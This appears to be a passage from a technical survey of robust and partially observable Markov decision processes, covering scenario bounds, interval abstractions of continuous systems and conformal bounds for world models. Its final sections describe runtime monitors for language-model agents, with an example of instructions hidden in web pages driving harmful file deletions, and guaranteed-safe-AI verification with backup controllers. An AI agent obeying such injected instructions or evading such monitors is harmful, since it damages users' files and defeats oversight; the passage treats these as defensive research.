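So far, the parameters have had one unknown value. But if a manufacturer ships many machines, each has its own detector, and sensitivity varies between detectors. An uncertain parametric MDP models this variation by drawing the parameters from a probability distribution, which may itself be unknown. Scheftelowitsch and colleagues (2017) and Badings and colleagues (2022) studied such models. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) samples a finite number of parameter values and computes a policy that is robust for all of them. Unlike work on a fixed list of environments, it aims for a policy that also works in environments outside the sample.

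The scenario approach supplies the guarantee for such new environments. Suppose the manufacturer has fixed the policy, picks N machines at random and determines the unsafe probability of each. Let λ be the highest of these values, and let ε be the share of future machines that the manufacturer is willing to let exceed the reported bound. If more than a share ε of all machines exceeds λ, then all N sampled machines must have come from the remaining, safer part of the production. The chance of this is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. Setting it equal to the permitted error probability β gives

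ε = 1 − β^(1/N).

For N = 300 and β = 0.05, ε is just under 0.01. If the worst of the 300 machines has an unsafe probability of 0.0105, the manufacturer can state with 95% confidence that at most 1% of future machines exceed 0.0105. The calculation does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the number of parameters. Lowering the 1% to 0.1% takes about 3,000 machines.

The manufacturer can also get a lower λ by accepting a higher ε. If it decides in advance to ignore the five worst of the 300 machines and report the sixth-highest value, about 3.5% of future machines may exceed that value, instead of 1%. The 3.5% comes from the same binomial calculation as a Clopper-Pearson limit for five failures in 300 trials.

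In practice, nobody knows the unsafe probability of a sampled machine exactly. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, learn an interval MDP for each sampled environment and combine both sources of error into a single PAC guarantee for unseen environments. Their method also lets the user trade risk against performance. To see why such a combination is possible, suppose we compute an upper bound on the unsafe probability of each of the 300 machines, with an error probability of 1/30,000 per bound. All 300 bounds are then correct with probability at least 99%, in which case the highest bound is at least the true λ. We can therefore say with at least 94% confidence that at most 1% of future machines have an unsafe probability above this highest bound.

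The calculation is not valid as it stands if the manufacturer picks a policy because it does well on the sampled machines, since that policy may suit these 300 better than the rest of the production. The manufacturer can test the chosen policy on a fresh sample. It can instead use the same sample and apply the general theory of scenario optimisation, but ε then also depends on how many of the sampled environments determine the chosen policy.

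A scenario bound doesn't limit how dangerous the machines above the limit are. In the worst case, they crash on every job, and a randomly chosen new machine then crashes on its next job with probability up to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0105, or about 0.020. The highest crash probability over the detector's whole range, 0.0106, is a bound for every machine, but it requires a known range and a correct formula. The scenario bound needs neither, but it assumes that future machines come from the same production as the sampled ones, so it doesn't cover a batch with detectors from a new supplier.

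## Uncertain models that are only partly observed

The earlier sections mostly assumed that the operator knows the system's state. Often the sensors show only part of it. For example, a drone's sensors may give only its approximate position, and a fault may stay hidden until it does damage. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds observations to an MDP. Each state produces an observation, several states may produce the same one, and a policy can use only past observations and actions. This definition also covers noisy sensors, because the state can include the latest sensor reading.

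### Beliefs

An operator who knows the transition probabilities can summarise the past in a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states the system may be in. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ from the old belief b. For every state s′ that produces z,

b′(s′) is proportional to Σ b(s) P(s, a, s′), summed over all s,

and b′ is 0 for all other states.

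Suppose the machine has run fast for one step and the job is not finished, but the operator cannot see whether there was a fault. A warning lamp lights after 90% of faults and after 5% of fault-free steps, and it is now lit. With the original probabilities, the belief in a fault is 0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.88), or about 0.29.

If two histories lead to the same belief, the same later actions lead to the same future probabilities, so the best policy needs only the belief. This turns the POMDP into an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, but there are infinitely many of them. A common alternative is a finite-state controller, a policy with a fixed number of memory states. It uses the current memory state and observation to choose the next action and memory state, possibly with some randomness.

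### Two environments and a probe

Suppose a machine has two buttons, one that finishes the job and one that crashes the machine. The crash button is the left one in environment A and the right one in environment B. The operator does not know which environment the machine is in but can run a harmless probe, which identifies the environment correctly with probability 0.9, independently each time.

If the environment is fixed, the operator can run three probes and act on the majority result. The majority is wrong if two or three probes are wrong, so the probability of an unsafe outcome is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028 in either environment.

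If nature can switch the environment between the probes and the button press, the probes don't help the operator. Nature can use A during the probes and B afterwards, and an operator who follows the probes then crashes the machine with probability 0.972. Tossing a coin instead limits the unsafe probability to 0.5. No policy does better, because nature can also toss a coin to choose the environment just before the press. If nature can choose the environment based on the operator's button, it can always pick the one in which that button is wrong, so the unsafe probability is 1.

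If the environment is fixed, the operator can lower the unsafe probability by probing more. Probing until one answer leads the other by two takes 2.4 probes on average and lowers the unsafe probability to 0.0122. Three memory states are enough for this, because the controller only has to store whether A is ahead by one, B is ahead by one or they are level. Waiting for a lead of three takes five memory states and lowers the unsafe probability to 0.0014. Each longer lead lowers it further but never to 0, so no policy is optimal if the operator must eventually press a button.

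This need for ever more memory is one reason POMDPs are hard to solve. As Suilen and colleagues recall, computing optimal policies over an unlimited horizon is undecidable even if all the probabilities are known, so no algorithm can do it for every POMDP.

### Why one belief is not enough

Suppose the engineer knows only that the machine's fault probability lies between 0.01 and 0.03, with the chance of finishing still 0.10. When the lamp lights, the belief in a fault is 0.17 at the low end and 0.38 at the high end. The operator therefore must track a set of beliefs, one for each possible model.

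Even that set is not enough, as Rasouli and Saghafian point out, because the models also differ in the rewards that the agent has already collected. For safety, the equivalent is the risk that the operator has already taken. Suppose a job has two phases, one of two models is right, and the operator chooses between actions a and b in the second phase:

| Model | Crash in phase 1 | Crash in phase 2 under a | Crash in phase 2 under b |
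|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Over the whole job, a is better than b, with a worst-case risk of 0.0397 against 0.0494, even though b has the lower worst case in the second phase alone (0.02 against 0.03). This is because the second-phase worst case for a occurs under model 2, and under that model the first phase was harmless. To get the best guarantee for the whole job, the operator has to remember how much risk has already been taken under each model.

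*Distributionally Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process with Moment-based Ambiguity* (Nakao, Jiang and Shen, 2019) avoids this difficulty with a strong assumption. At the end of each period, the decision maker learns the transition and observation probabilities that applied during it, and can then use them to update a single belief correctly, although the probabilities may change in the next period. The main example is a flu epidemic, where data on humidity, travel and changes in the virus become available afterwards. In the probing example, the decision maker would learn the environment after a single probe, which removes the problem if the environment is fixed but does not help at all if nature can switch it.

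### Fixed and changing probabilities give different answers

With full observation, a rectangular uncertainty set and no step limit, the worst-case unsafe probability is the same whether the transition probabilities stay fixed or can change during the run. With partial observation, the two cases can differ, even if a run never visits the same state twice.

Suppose an operator must press the button that matches a hidden switch, which is either up or down, and the wrong button causes a crash. First a lamp shows red or blue with equal probability. In half of all runs the switch follows the lamp, going up after red and down after blue. In the other half a relay sets the switch to up with some probability q between 0.1 and 0.9, and to down otherwise. The operator sees the lamp but not whether the relay is in control. The model has a single relay state for both colours, so q is the only uncertain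 number and the uncertainty set is rectangular.

An operator who trusts the lamp is wrong with probability 0.5(1 − q) after red and 0.5q after blue. If q is fixed, these average to 0.25 for every value of q. If nature can choose q after seeing the lamp, it picks 0.1 after red and 0.9 after blue, and the unsafe probability is 0.45. No other policy has a better guarantee in either case. If the operator could see the switch, the unsafe probability would be 0 in both cases.

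Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) explain the difference in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*. Good policies here react to earlier observations, which nature can exploit, whereas the best policy in the fully observed case needs no memory. In their example, which is also rectangular and has a limited number of steps, the agent can guarantee an expected reward of 66⅔ if nature's choices are fixed and 65½ if they are not.

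They also describe cases in between, and use "stickiness" for the rule about when a choice by nature becomes permanent. A dented propeller blade gives a drone a fixed but unknown probability of drifting, while wind gives it a changing one. If a city tries out different places for its drone monitors before settling on one, the probability of detection changes at first and then stays fixed.

Suilen and colleagues credit Osogami (2015) with showing that, for discounted rewards, the two kinds of uncertainty again give the same result if the set is rectangular by state and action and nature has no memory. In the lamp example, a nature without memory could not react to the colour, so the unsafe probability would be 0.25 in both cases. An engineer who assumes that nature has no memory has to rule out, for instance, that the lamp and the relay share a circuit.

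Published methods make different assumptions, often unstated. Of the six methods that Bovy and colleagues classify, four let nature change its choices over time and choose after seeing the agent's action. The other two, which use convex optimisation, fix nature's choices at the start. In one of the first four, the problem statement describes a single unknown model that never changes, but the algorithm solves the version in which the model can change. A safety bound computed this way would still be valid, though perhaps too high.

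Bovy and colleagues make such assumptions explicit by translating each version into a game between two players who may each see only part of the state. They prove that when the number of steps is limited, the game has a Nash equilibrium, so a policy with the best possible guarantee exists. They leave this question open for discounted rewards over an unlimited horizon.

### Proving a bound for a given controller

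Although finding the best policy is undecidable in general, checking a given finite-state controller is decidable. The engineer pairs every state of the model with every memory state of the controller, as in the product with an automaton. The controller determines the actions, so the result is a Markov chain with uncertain transition probabilities. If the uncertainty set is rectangular by state and action, robust value iteration gives an upper bound on the probability of unsafe behavior.

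Suppose the environment in the probing example is fixed, but the probe's accuracy is known only to lie between 0.85 and 0.92. For the controller that waits for a lead of two, the worst case is an accuracy of 0.85 in every memory state. The unsafe probability is therefore at most 0.15²/(0.15² + 0.85²), or about 0.030. This bound holds whether or not the accuracy changes from one probe to the next.

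As with automata, the bound can be loose if nature's choices are fixed, because each copy of a state can get its own probabilities. For the controller that follows the lamp, the relay state has one copy for red and one for blue, so the bound is 0.45 even if q is fixed. To get 0.25, the engineer has to treat q as a shared parameter and use the methods of the previous section.

### Searching for a controller

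The proof of a bound does not depend on how the engineer found the controller, so the search can use methods that have no guarantee of their own. A search over deterministic controllers of a given size has only finitely many candidates, but it can miss much better controllers that use randomness. For example, the controller with three memory states presses a button as soon as one answer leads by two. If it instead presses with probability 0.1 at that point, and otherwise goes back to a lead of one and probes again, the unsafe probability falls from 0.0122 to 0.0026 with no extra memory. The average number of probes rises from 2.4 to about 14.

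With randomness, the search becomes a continuous optimisation problem. It is not convex, because the value equations multiply the controller's unknown probabilities by the unknown values of V, and a local optimum may therefore be far from the best solution. Suilen and colleagues list three main approaches:

- Convex optimisation, in work by Suilen and colleagues (2020) and Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021). Methods of this kind replace the difficult problem with a series of convex ones, each of which approximates it near the current controller.
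- Robust versions of value iteration, which work on beliefs instead of states.
- Recurrent neural networks, which Galesloot and colleagues use in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*. Such a network condenses the history into a list of numbers that it updates after every observation.

After using convex optimisation, the engineer should recompute the final controller's bound in the original model, because the value from an approximate problem may not hold there. A recurrent network's memory consists of real numbers and can take too many values to list, so proving a bound by the product method requires extracting a finite-state controller from the network. Simulating the network can estimate its probability of unsafe behaviour in the models the engineer tries, but does not cover the rest of the uncertainty set.

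Another way to search is to find the worst model for the current controller, improve the controller for that model, and repeat. This can cycle between the same controllers. If the operator of the two buttons has no probe, the best response to environment A is the right button. The worst environment for that button is B, where the best response is the left button, and the worst environment for the left button is A again. Each of these policies crashes with probability 1 in one environment, while tossing a coin guarantees a 0.5 probability of avoiding a crash. The search therefore has to consider several models at once or change the controller only a little in each round.

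### Bounds from beliefs, and a test on epidemics

The algorithm by Nakao and colleagues keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best worst-case reward for every belief, and explores the beliefs where the gap between the bounds matters most. Both bounds are valid at any time under the paper's assumptions. The usual proof that the gap closes does not apply because nature has infinitely many choices, so the paper shows the gap closing only in experiments.

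In these experiments, a health authority cannot see directly whether there is an epidemic and chooses between three levels of restrictions and an inspection. The researchers compared three policies. The first assumes that the estimated transition probabilities are right, and the last guards against the worst probabilities in an L1 set. The policy in between guards against the worst distribution over possible probabilities, subject to a limit on their average deviation from the estimate. They simulated each policy 5,000 times against each kind of nature. The table gives the reward that a policy exceeded in 95% of runs (higher is better):

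| Policy guards against | Estimated probabilities | Limited average deviation | Worst case in the L1 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −657 | −696 | −711 |
| limited average deviation | −669 | −678 | −706 |
| worst case in the L1 set | −689 | −692 | −699 |

Each policy did best against the kind of nature it was designed for. Guarding against the worst case improved the result by 12 in that case but worsened it by 32 when the estimates were right. The median rewards against the worst case were −597, −594 and −598, so the most cautious policy had no advantage in a typical run. Only one transition distribution was uncertain in this comparison, and the rewards were simulated on a model with two states, so they are weak evidence of how such policies would perform in larger systems.

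### A finite list of partly observed models

If experts disagree about how a system works, the analyst can list their models and look for one policy that does well in all of them. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025) show in *Multi-Environment POMDPs* that such a list reduces to a single POMDP in which nature chooses the initial belief. When the operator can see the state but not the environment, the construction places all the environments side by side in one model, and the initial belief gives the probability of each one.

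Suppose the probe is right with probability 0.9 in environment A but only 0.7 in B. With three probes and a majority vote, the unsafe probability is 0.028 in A and 0.216 in B. The operator can make these probabilities equal by deciding for B with probability 0.435 when two probes indicate A and one indicates B. The unsafe probability is then 0.134 in both environments.

To show that this is the best possible guarantee for three probes, suppose that A has a prior probability of 0.4375. Bayes' rule then gives both environments equal probability when exactly two probes indicate A, and no policy has an average unsafe probability below 0.134. A policy's worst case is never lower than its average, so no policy can guarantee less than 0.134. Finding the best guarantee therefore also means finding the most difficult prior. Knowing that prior is not enough to find the right policy, because the majority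 vote is also optimal on average for it but crashes with probability 0.216 in B.

Bovy and colleagues give an exact algorithm for the version with an unknown initial belief, and an approximate one that works on a selection of beliefs. They show that both can compute policies for standard POMDP test problems extended to several environments. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) shows that if the number of steps is limited, the problem is still in PSPACE when we don't know which model on the list is right, as it is for a single known POMDP.

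### Success with probability 1

Some questions are easier if the requirement has to hold with probability exactly 1. Suilen and colleagues report the following results for deciding whether a suitable policy exists:

| Requirement that must hold with probability 1 | MDP with a list of environments | POMDP with known probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
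| Parity condition | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. With only two environments, polynomial time is enough even for parity conditions.

Lists of environments are easier than POMDPs because the operator sees the state and only has to remember which environments are still possible. A transition can only rule out environments permanently, so with n environments, the set of possible environments changes at most n − 1 times. In a POMDP, the set of possible states can shrink and grow again, and a run can pass through exponentially many different sets.

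In the probing example, no policy finishes the job safely with probability 1, because every series of answers is possible in both environments. If the probe gave no answer 10% of the time, instead of a wrong one, the operator could repeat it until it answered and then be certain of pressing the right button. A probe that gave a wrong answer even 0.1% of the time would not be enough. Whether a policy can succeed with probability 1 therefore depends on which observations are possible, while whether it can keep the probability of failure below a limit such as 0.01 also depends on how likely those observations are.

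### Uncertain POMDPs in general

*Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) settles most of the corresponding questions for uncertain POMDPs in which nature can change its choices at every step. The uncertainty sets are rectangular by state and action and have finitely many corners. Nature can produce any distribution in such a set by choosing among the corners at random, which turns the problem into a game with finitely many moves. The paper also proves that every game of this kind translates into an uncertain POMDP, so lower bounds on the difficulty of the games also apply to uncertain POMDPs.

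| Requirement | With probability 1 | With probability arbitrarily close to 1 | With at least a given probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter an unsafe state | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| Reach a target, nature sees the state | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable |
| Reach a target, nature sees only part of the state | open | undecidable | undecidable |

An algorithm can therefore decide whether some policy rules out a crash, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy keeps the probability of a crash below 1%. With full observation, the problems in the last column would be in both NP and coNP for all these requirements. The running times assume that the input lists every corner. Latha and colleagues include interval models among their examples, but listing the corners of an interval model may take exponential time.

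Because the problem is undecidable, a better controller may still exist after a search fails, perhaps one with more memory. In the probing example with an accuracy of 0.9, a controller that presses at a lead of two misses a limit of 0.01, but one that waits for a lead of three meets it easily.

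## Continuous dynamics and learned world models

The models in the earlier sections have finitely many states, but a drone's position or a machine's temperature can take any value in a range. According to Suilen and colleagues, a popular approach in control theory is to divide the range into cells and treat each cell as a state of a finite model. If that model is an interval MDP whose intervals cover both the error from using cells and the error from limited data, robust value iteration gives a bound for the original system.

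### From cells to intervals

Suppose the machine's temperature follows the rule

next temperature = temperature − cooling + noise,

where the controller chooses the cooling and the noise is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1 degree. One cell covers 60 to 65 degrees and the next one down covers 55 to 60. If the controller always cools by exactly 5 degrees, a machine at 62.5 degrees is certain to move to the lower cell, but a machine at 60 does so only with probability 0.5. The finite model records only the cell, so this transition gets an interval from 0.5 to 1. The width of this interval is discretisation error. It would remain even with unlimited data, because the noise distribution is already known exactly.

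To carry a bound back to the original system, let Wₙ(x) be the true probability that a run starting at temperature x becomes unsafe within n steps, and let Vₙ(s) be the worst-case value of the cell s that contains x. If the bound holds for n − 1 steps, then

Wₙ(x) ≤ Σ pₓ(s′) Vₙ₋₁(s′) ≤ Vₙ(s), summed over all cells s′,

where pₓ(s′) is the true probability of moving from x to cell s′. The second inequality holds because nature could have chosen pₓ itself. For n = 0 the bound holds if every cell that touches the unsafe region counts as unsafe, so it holds for every n. The intervals must contain pₓ for every x in the cell. As x usually differs from one visit to the next, the probabilities can change during a run, which robust value iteration allows.

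A method that needs less computation gives each group of states a single representative. Zacchia Lun and colleagues show for finite chains that the representative need not be one of the states in the group. In the earlier example, a crash follows 3% of the technician's faults and 7% of the trainee's. Using either one to represent both gives an error of 4 percentage points for the other, while an invented state with the average, 5%, is off by only 2 points for each. With any single representative, however, the analyst has to add an allowance for errors that accumulate from step to step, whereas intervals already include it.

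### Aiming at the centre of a cell

The controller measures the exact temperature, so it can always aim at 57.5, cooling by 2.5 degrees from 60 and by 7.5 degrees from 65. The next temperature is then 57.5 plus noise, wherever in the cell the machine started. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) builds its finite models this way. Each action aims at the centre of a target cell, and is available in a starting cell only if the controller can hit that centre from every point in the starting cell. This removes the discretisation error from the transition probabilities, so the method can also give bounds without a step limit. Most other methods of this kind cannot, because their errors grow with the number of steps.

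The method requires known linear dynamics and enough control to bring the system to a chosen state in one time step. A drone with a single thruster cannot reach a chosen position and speed in one step, so Badings and colleagues combine two steps into one. The combined model describes the drone only at every second step, so its bound does not by itself rule out a collision in between.

A weaker controller may leave the finite model without any actions. If the machine's fan can cool by at most 5 degrees, it can reach 57.5 only from temperatures between 57.5 and 62.5. No 5-degree cell lies entirely within that range, and the same is true for every other centre. *Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis* (Coppola, Peruffo and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-dimensional example and proposes actions that aim at several cells at once. From anywhere between 60 and 65 degrees, the fan can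 reach 57.5 or 62.5, depending on the exact temperature, so the model leaves the choice between them to nature.

This creates an action, but the resulting bound can be very loose. Nature can choose 62.5 every time, so in the worst case the machine never leaves its cell. When the target is 62.5, the real machine has an even chance of ending up below that temperature, and from there the fan brings it to the lower cell. Halving the cells solves the problem here, because the fan can reach 58.75 from every temperature between 60 and 62.5. But in a model with six dimensions, halving every cell along each dimension multiplies the number of cells by 64.

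### Few samples for many transitions

If the noise distribution is unknown, the analyst records N samples of the noise, adds each one to the target point and counts how many results fall in each cell. Badings and colleagues assume that the noise is independent from step to step and does not depend on the state, so the same samples can be used for every transition. In their model of a satellite docking with another, 3,200 samples determine the probability intervals of about 339 million transitions. These intervals are dependent because they share samples, but the union bound does not require independence. On a regular grid, a transition probability depends only on where the cell lies relative to the target point, so there are only about 6.4 million different intervals. For a total confidence of 95%, each may miss the true probability with probability at most 7.9 × 10⁻⁹.

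Their interval comes from the scenario approach, but its formula is that of the Clopper-Pearson interval with the permitted error β divided by N. A single calculation does not need this division, because the analyst fixes the cells before sampling, so the number of samples in a cell is an ordinary binomial count. With 3,200 samples and β = 0.01, the division makes the interval about 1.8 times as wide.

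Dividing β by the sample size N does keep the intervals valid under repeated checking. The program starts with 25 samples and doubles their number until the bound meets the requirement or has no realistic chance of doing so. Kueffner and colleagues reject the proof behind this loop because it allows an error probability of β at every check. But the intervals actually fail with probability at most β/N at each check. Over sample sizes of 25, 50, 100 and so on, these probabilities add up to at most 0.08β, so the intervals keep their stated confidence even though the proof does not establish it.

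A more serious gap is that Badings and colleagues assign probability 0 to cells in which no sample lands, although their own formula would allow up to 0.0085 with the satellite's settings. As with observed frequencies, the model then excludes any rare gust that the samples miss. This convention is also why Bahmani and colleagues can class these models as stable, meaning that nature cannot remove any transition. Keeping the upper limit of 0.0085 would close the gap, but the lower limits for these cells would then be 0.

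### One transition with an unknown mass

*Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to systems with unknown parameters. Its example is a drone whose mass lies between 0.75 and 1.25 kg, with no information about which values are more likely. The controller uses a mass of 1 kg. At that mass, a drone at rest would reach 5 metres per second after a force of 5 newtons is applied for one second, but the true speed, before noise, is between 4 and 6.67. Each noise sample therefore gives a box of possible next states instead of a single point. The box has to contain the next states for every possible mass, starting point in the cell and permitted force.

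A box wholly inside the target cell counts as a hit whatever the mass is, while a box that only touches the cell may or may not be a hit. The transition probability therefore lies between the probability that a box falls wholly inside the cell and the probability that it touches it.

Suppose that 620 of 1,000 boxes lie inside the cell and 680 touch it, including those 620. With a permitted error of 0.005 on each side, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(1/0.005)/2000), or about 0.051. The interval then runs from 0.57 to 0.73 and has a confidence of 99%. If the two shares stayed the same with more samples, the interval would change as follows:

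| Samples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.569 | 0.731 | 0.163 |
| 10,000 | 0.604 | 0.696 | 0.093 |
| 100,000 | 0.615 | 0.685 | 0.070 |
| no limit | 0.620 | 0.680 | 0.060 |

With 1,000 samples, sampling error accounts for almost two thirds of the width. The remaining 0.06 comes from the boxes. To reduce it, the engineer has to weigh the drone more accurately or use a different grid. (*Probabilities Are Not Enough* uses Hoeffding's inequality only for the upper bound. Its formula for the lower bound again divides the permitted error by N and would give 0.55, compared with 0.58 for Clopper-Pearson.)

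If no box fits inside a cell, the lower bound is 0. The paper's definition of an interval MDP excludes intervals with a lower bound of 0, but its formula produces them. This is not a problem in the drone example, because the task is limited to 12 steps and robust value iteration runs for 12 rounds. The boxes add some looseness because they allow the drone's mass to change at every step, although a real drone's mass stays the same throughout the flight.

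### Bounds obtained in experiments

All the tasks in the two papers by Badings and colleagues ask for the probability of reaching a goal, or staying in a given range, without entering an unsafe region:

| System | Dimensions | Cells | Noise samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking satellite that must avoid a third satellite | 6 | 158,125 | 3,200 | at least 0.56 guaranteed, 0.74 in simulation |
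| Drone in strong turbulence | 6 | 25,515 | 3,200 | at least 0.75 guaranteed |
| Heating for two rooms | 4 | 35,721 | up to 12,800 | guarantees improve with more samples |
| Drone with uncertain mass | 2 | 480 | 20,000 | guarantees held in simulation for every mass in the range |

The bound limits the satellite's probability of failure to 0.44, where failure includes running out of time and leaving the grid. The researchers deliberately made the noise strong, so weaker noise would give a smaller figure. Very small risks would still need far more data. With the satellite's settings, it takes about 3.4 million samples to bring the upper limit on the per-step probability of entering a cell that no sample reached below one in 100,000.

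For the turbulence test, the researchers also built a model from observed frequencies alone. It predicted much higher success probabilities than its controllers achieved in simulation, whereas the interval model's guarantees held. This supports the use of intervals, but the researchers state no confidence level for the whole model behind the 0.75 figure. They allowed an error of 0.01 for each transition, and with one action per cell there are at least 25,515 different intervals, so the errors sum to far more than 1. The assumption of independent noise is also questionable for turbulence, because a real gust can last for several control steps.

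In the test with the uncertain mass, the success probability of a controller built for a mass of exactly 1 kg fell below the guaranteed value for 6% of starting states when the true mass was at the edge of the range. The noise was almost zero, so this result isolates the effect of the mass.

Memory limits both methods. For the satellite, Badings and colleagues reduced the model by merging cells with similar success probabilities at each time step and giving each group its members' lowest value. This kept the bound valid and made it possible to complete a run with 20,000 samples that had otherwise exceeded 64 gigabytes. For a building with five rooms and ten temperatures, *Probabilities Are Not Enough* models each room separately and treats the influence of its neighbours as an unknown disturbance, based on a temperature difference of up to 5 degrees. The finest grid then took eight minutes.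 Without this separation, even a two-room model on the coarsest grid was too large for the computer.

### When the dynamics are unknown

These methods still need equations for the system. According to Bahmani and colleagues, Nazeri and colleagues replace the equations with a known Lipschitz constant, a number L such that two states at a distance d lead to next states at most L × d apart if the noise is the same. Suppose L is 1.2 and a machine at 62.5 degrees moves to 57. Every temperature in its 5-degree cell is at most 2.5 degrees away, so from any of them the same noise would have taken the machine to between 54 and 60. The analyst can count these ranges in the same way as the boxes. Some of the resulting probability intervals include 0, so nature can set the probabilities of those transitions to 0.

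The bound is reliable only if L is valid. If a fan switches off abruptly at 63 degrees, two almost equal temperatures can lead to very different later temperatures, so no finite L is valid. We can use records to show that a proposed L is too small but not that it is large enough, because the steepest change among a finite number of noise-free observations may be smaller than the true constant but never larger.

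Gaussian-process regression gives a more flexible error bound. It fits a function to the data and calculates a standard deviation for each point, which is small near the observations and larger elsewhere. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* cites Jackson and colleagues (2020), who used this technique to verify unknown systems. If the prediction is 57 degrees, the standard deviation is 0.4 and the analyst can justify multiplying it by 3, the noise-free next temperature lies between 55.8 and 58.2. A guarantee needs a multiplier that works for all points at once. The usual theorems provide one if the analyst can limit how irregular the true function is. Like L, this limit has to come from knowledge of the system. Without it, the range is Bayesian and depends on the prior.

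### Neural world models

A neural world model is a network that predicts the next state, or the next camera image, from the current one and an action. It can represent systems for which nobody has equations, but its predictions have no error bound. Some researchers use a Lipschitz constant to derive one. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* cites Knuth and colleagues (2021) and Chou and colleagues (2021), who use neural networks to plan motions with probabilistic guarantees for systems without random noise.

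Conformal prediction needs no such constant. Suppose an engineer has 19 recorded flights that were not used in training. A flight's error is the largest distance between its predicted and actual positions at any step, and r is the largest of the 19 errors. If a new flight comes from the same source as the recorded ones, each of the 20 flights is equally likely to have the largest error, so the new flight's error exceeds r with probability at most 1/20. A flight whose predicted path stays more than r away from every obstacle then crashes into one with probability at most 1/20.

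Scoring whole flights matters because an error limit that holds for 99% of single steps could fail somewhere in 64% of flights with 64 steps. The 5% is an average over both the records and the new flight. The engineer needs 59 flights for a two-layer guarantee that, with 95% confidence, at most 5% of future flights exceed r. The calculation is the same as for the sampled machines in the section on shared parameters.

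The guarantee is valid however bad the network is, but a very bad network makes r so large that the guarantee is useless. The guarantee assumes that flights come "from the same source", meaning the same kind of drone, similar weather and the same controller. If the engineer uses r to widen the safety margin, the controller chooses different routes, and the recorded flights no longer represent the flights it produces.

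When a model predicts images, even a small error can be dangerous. A pedestrian may fill only 200 of an image's 65,536 pixels, or 0.3%, so a model that leaves the pedestrian out can still have a low average pixel error. Engineers therefore have to measure errors in physical quantities, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. If a second network estimates these distances from camera images, its error needs a bound too. The safety margin is then the sum of the two error bounds, and the probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities.

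### Policies optimised against the model

Suppose a drone can take any of 1,000 routes, and its world model omits a power line on ten of them. The model passes a test on recorded flights with an error rate of about 1%, because the drone chose its routes at random in those flights. A planner then searches the model for the shortest safe route. If the shortest routes look safe only because the model omits their power lines, the planner always picks one of the ten bad routes, and the probability of a crash is 100%.

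The new policy changes which states the system visits, and the planner's search favours states where the model is too optimistic. If the new policy takes no route more than c times as often as the recorded flights did, its error rate is at most c times the recorded one. Here the drone always takes a route it previously took once in 1,000 flights, so c is 1,000 and the limit is ten times the maximum possible probability. In systems with many steps, the engineer cannot calculate c without knowing how often the new policy actually visits each state.

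The earlier noise samples avoid this problem because the noise does not depend on the state or the action. A new policy changes where the drone flies but not the wind. The problem returns if turbulence is stronger near buildings and all the samples come from open air.

An engineer can deal with the shift by using an error bound that covers all states, such as one based on a Lipschitz constant or a Gaussian process, and that widens where there are no data. Another option is to restrict the new policy to actions that the records cover well, as in safe policy improvement. A third is to hold the policy fixed and run new tests. If 300 independent flights under supervision produce no crash, the crash probability is below 1% with 95% confidence, however poor the world model is. An engineer who repeats the test has to divide the permitted error among the repetitions, as described earlier.

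### Markov chains learned from the runs of AI agents

Pro2Guard and AgentGuard, two systems from 2025, apply probabilistic model checking to language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a web browser or a file system. Pro2Guard reduces recorded runs to a small number of abstract states, estimates a Markov chain from the transitions between them, and intervenes when the computed probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds a threshold. AgentGuard learns an MDP and updates it while the agent runs.

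The states might be combinations of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has read an external web page and whether it is about to delete a file. A model with these states is easy to check, but a language model's next step can depend on the whole conversation. Suppose that 98% of recorded deletions follow a user's request and do harm in 1% of cases, while 2% follow an instruction hidden in a web page and do harm in 60%. A model with a single state for "about to delete" estimates a risk of 2.2%. If attackers later cause half of all deletions, the true risk is 30.5%. A PAC bound on the transition probability applies to the recorded mixture, so it would not reveal the change, however many recorded runs the engineer collects.

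Splitting the state by the source of the instruction fixes this example if the program can recognise the source. Other changes are harder to capture. An update to the language model can change every transition probability, and the interventions change which runs occur. The threshold should also apply to an upper confidence limit instead of the estimate, because an estimate of 0 would never trigger an intervention.

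### The world model in guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a general programme of this kind in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It combines a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The proof may be probabilistic, for instance showing that the chance of harm is below some limit.

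The safety guarantee depends mostly on the world model, because the proof applies to the real world only as far as the model does. Let λ be the proven upper bound on the probability of harm in the model, and η the probability that events in a run go outside what the model allows. The real probability of harm is then at most λ + η. A better proof can lower λ but not η, so if η is 1%, lowering λ from one in a thousand to one in a million hardly changes the total. For rare events, a claim about η has to rest largely on established science or engineering knowledge, because testing it by observation alone would take too many runs.

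The main objection is that nobody can write down such a model for open-ended tasks that involve people, institutions or other AI systems. A capable system that searches for effective plans may also find exactly the plans for which the model is wrong, like the planner with the missing power lines. One argument for the programme is that the model need not be accurate if it is conservative enough, like an interval MDP with wide intervals. A monitor can also compare observations with the model and switch to a simple backup controller when the two differ. This helps if the difference appears before the harm and the backup controller is safe in that situation.

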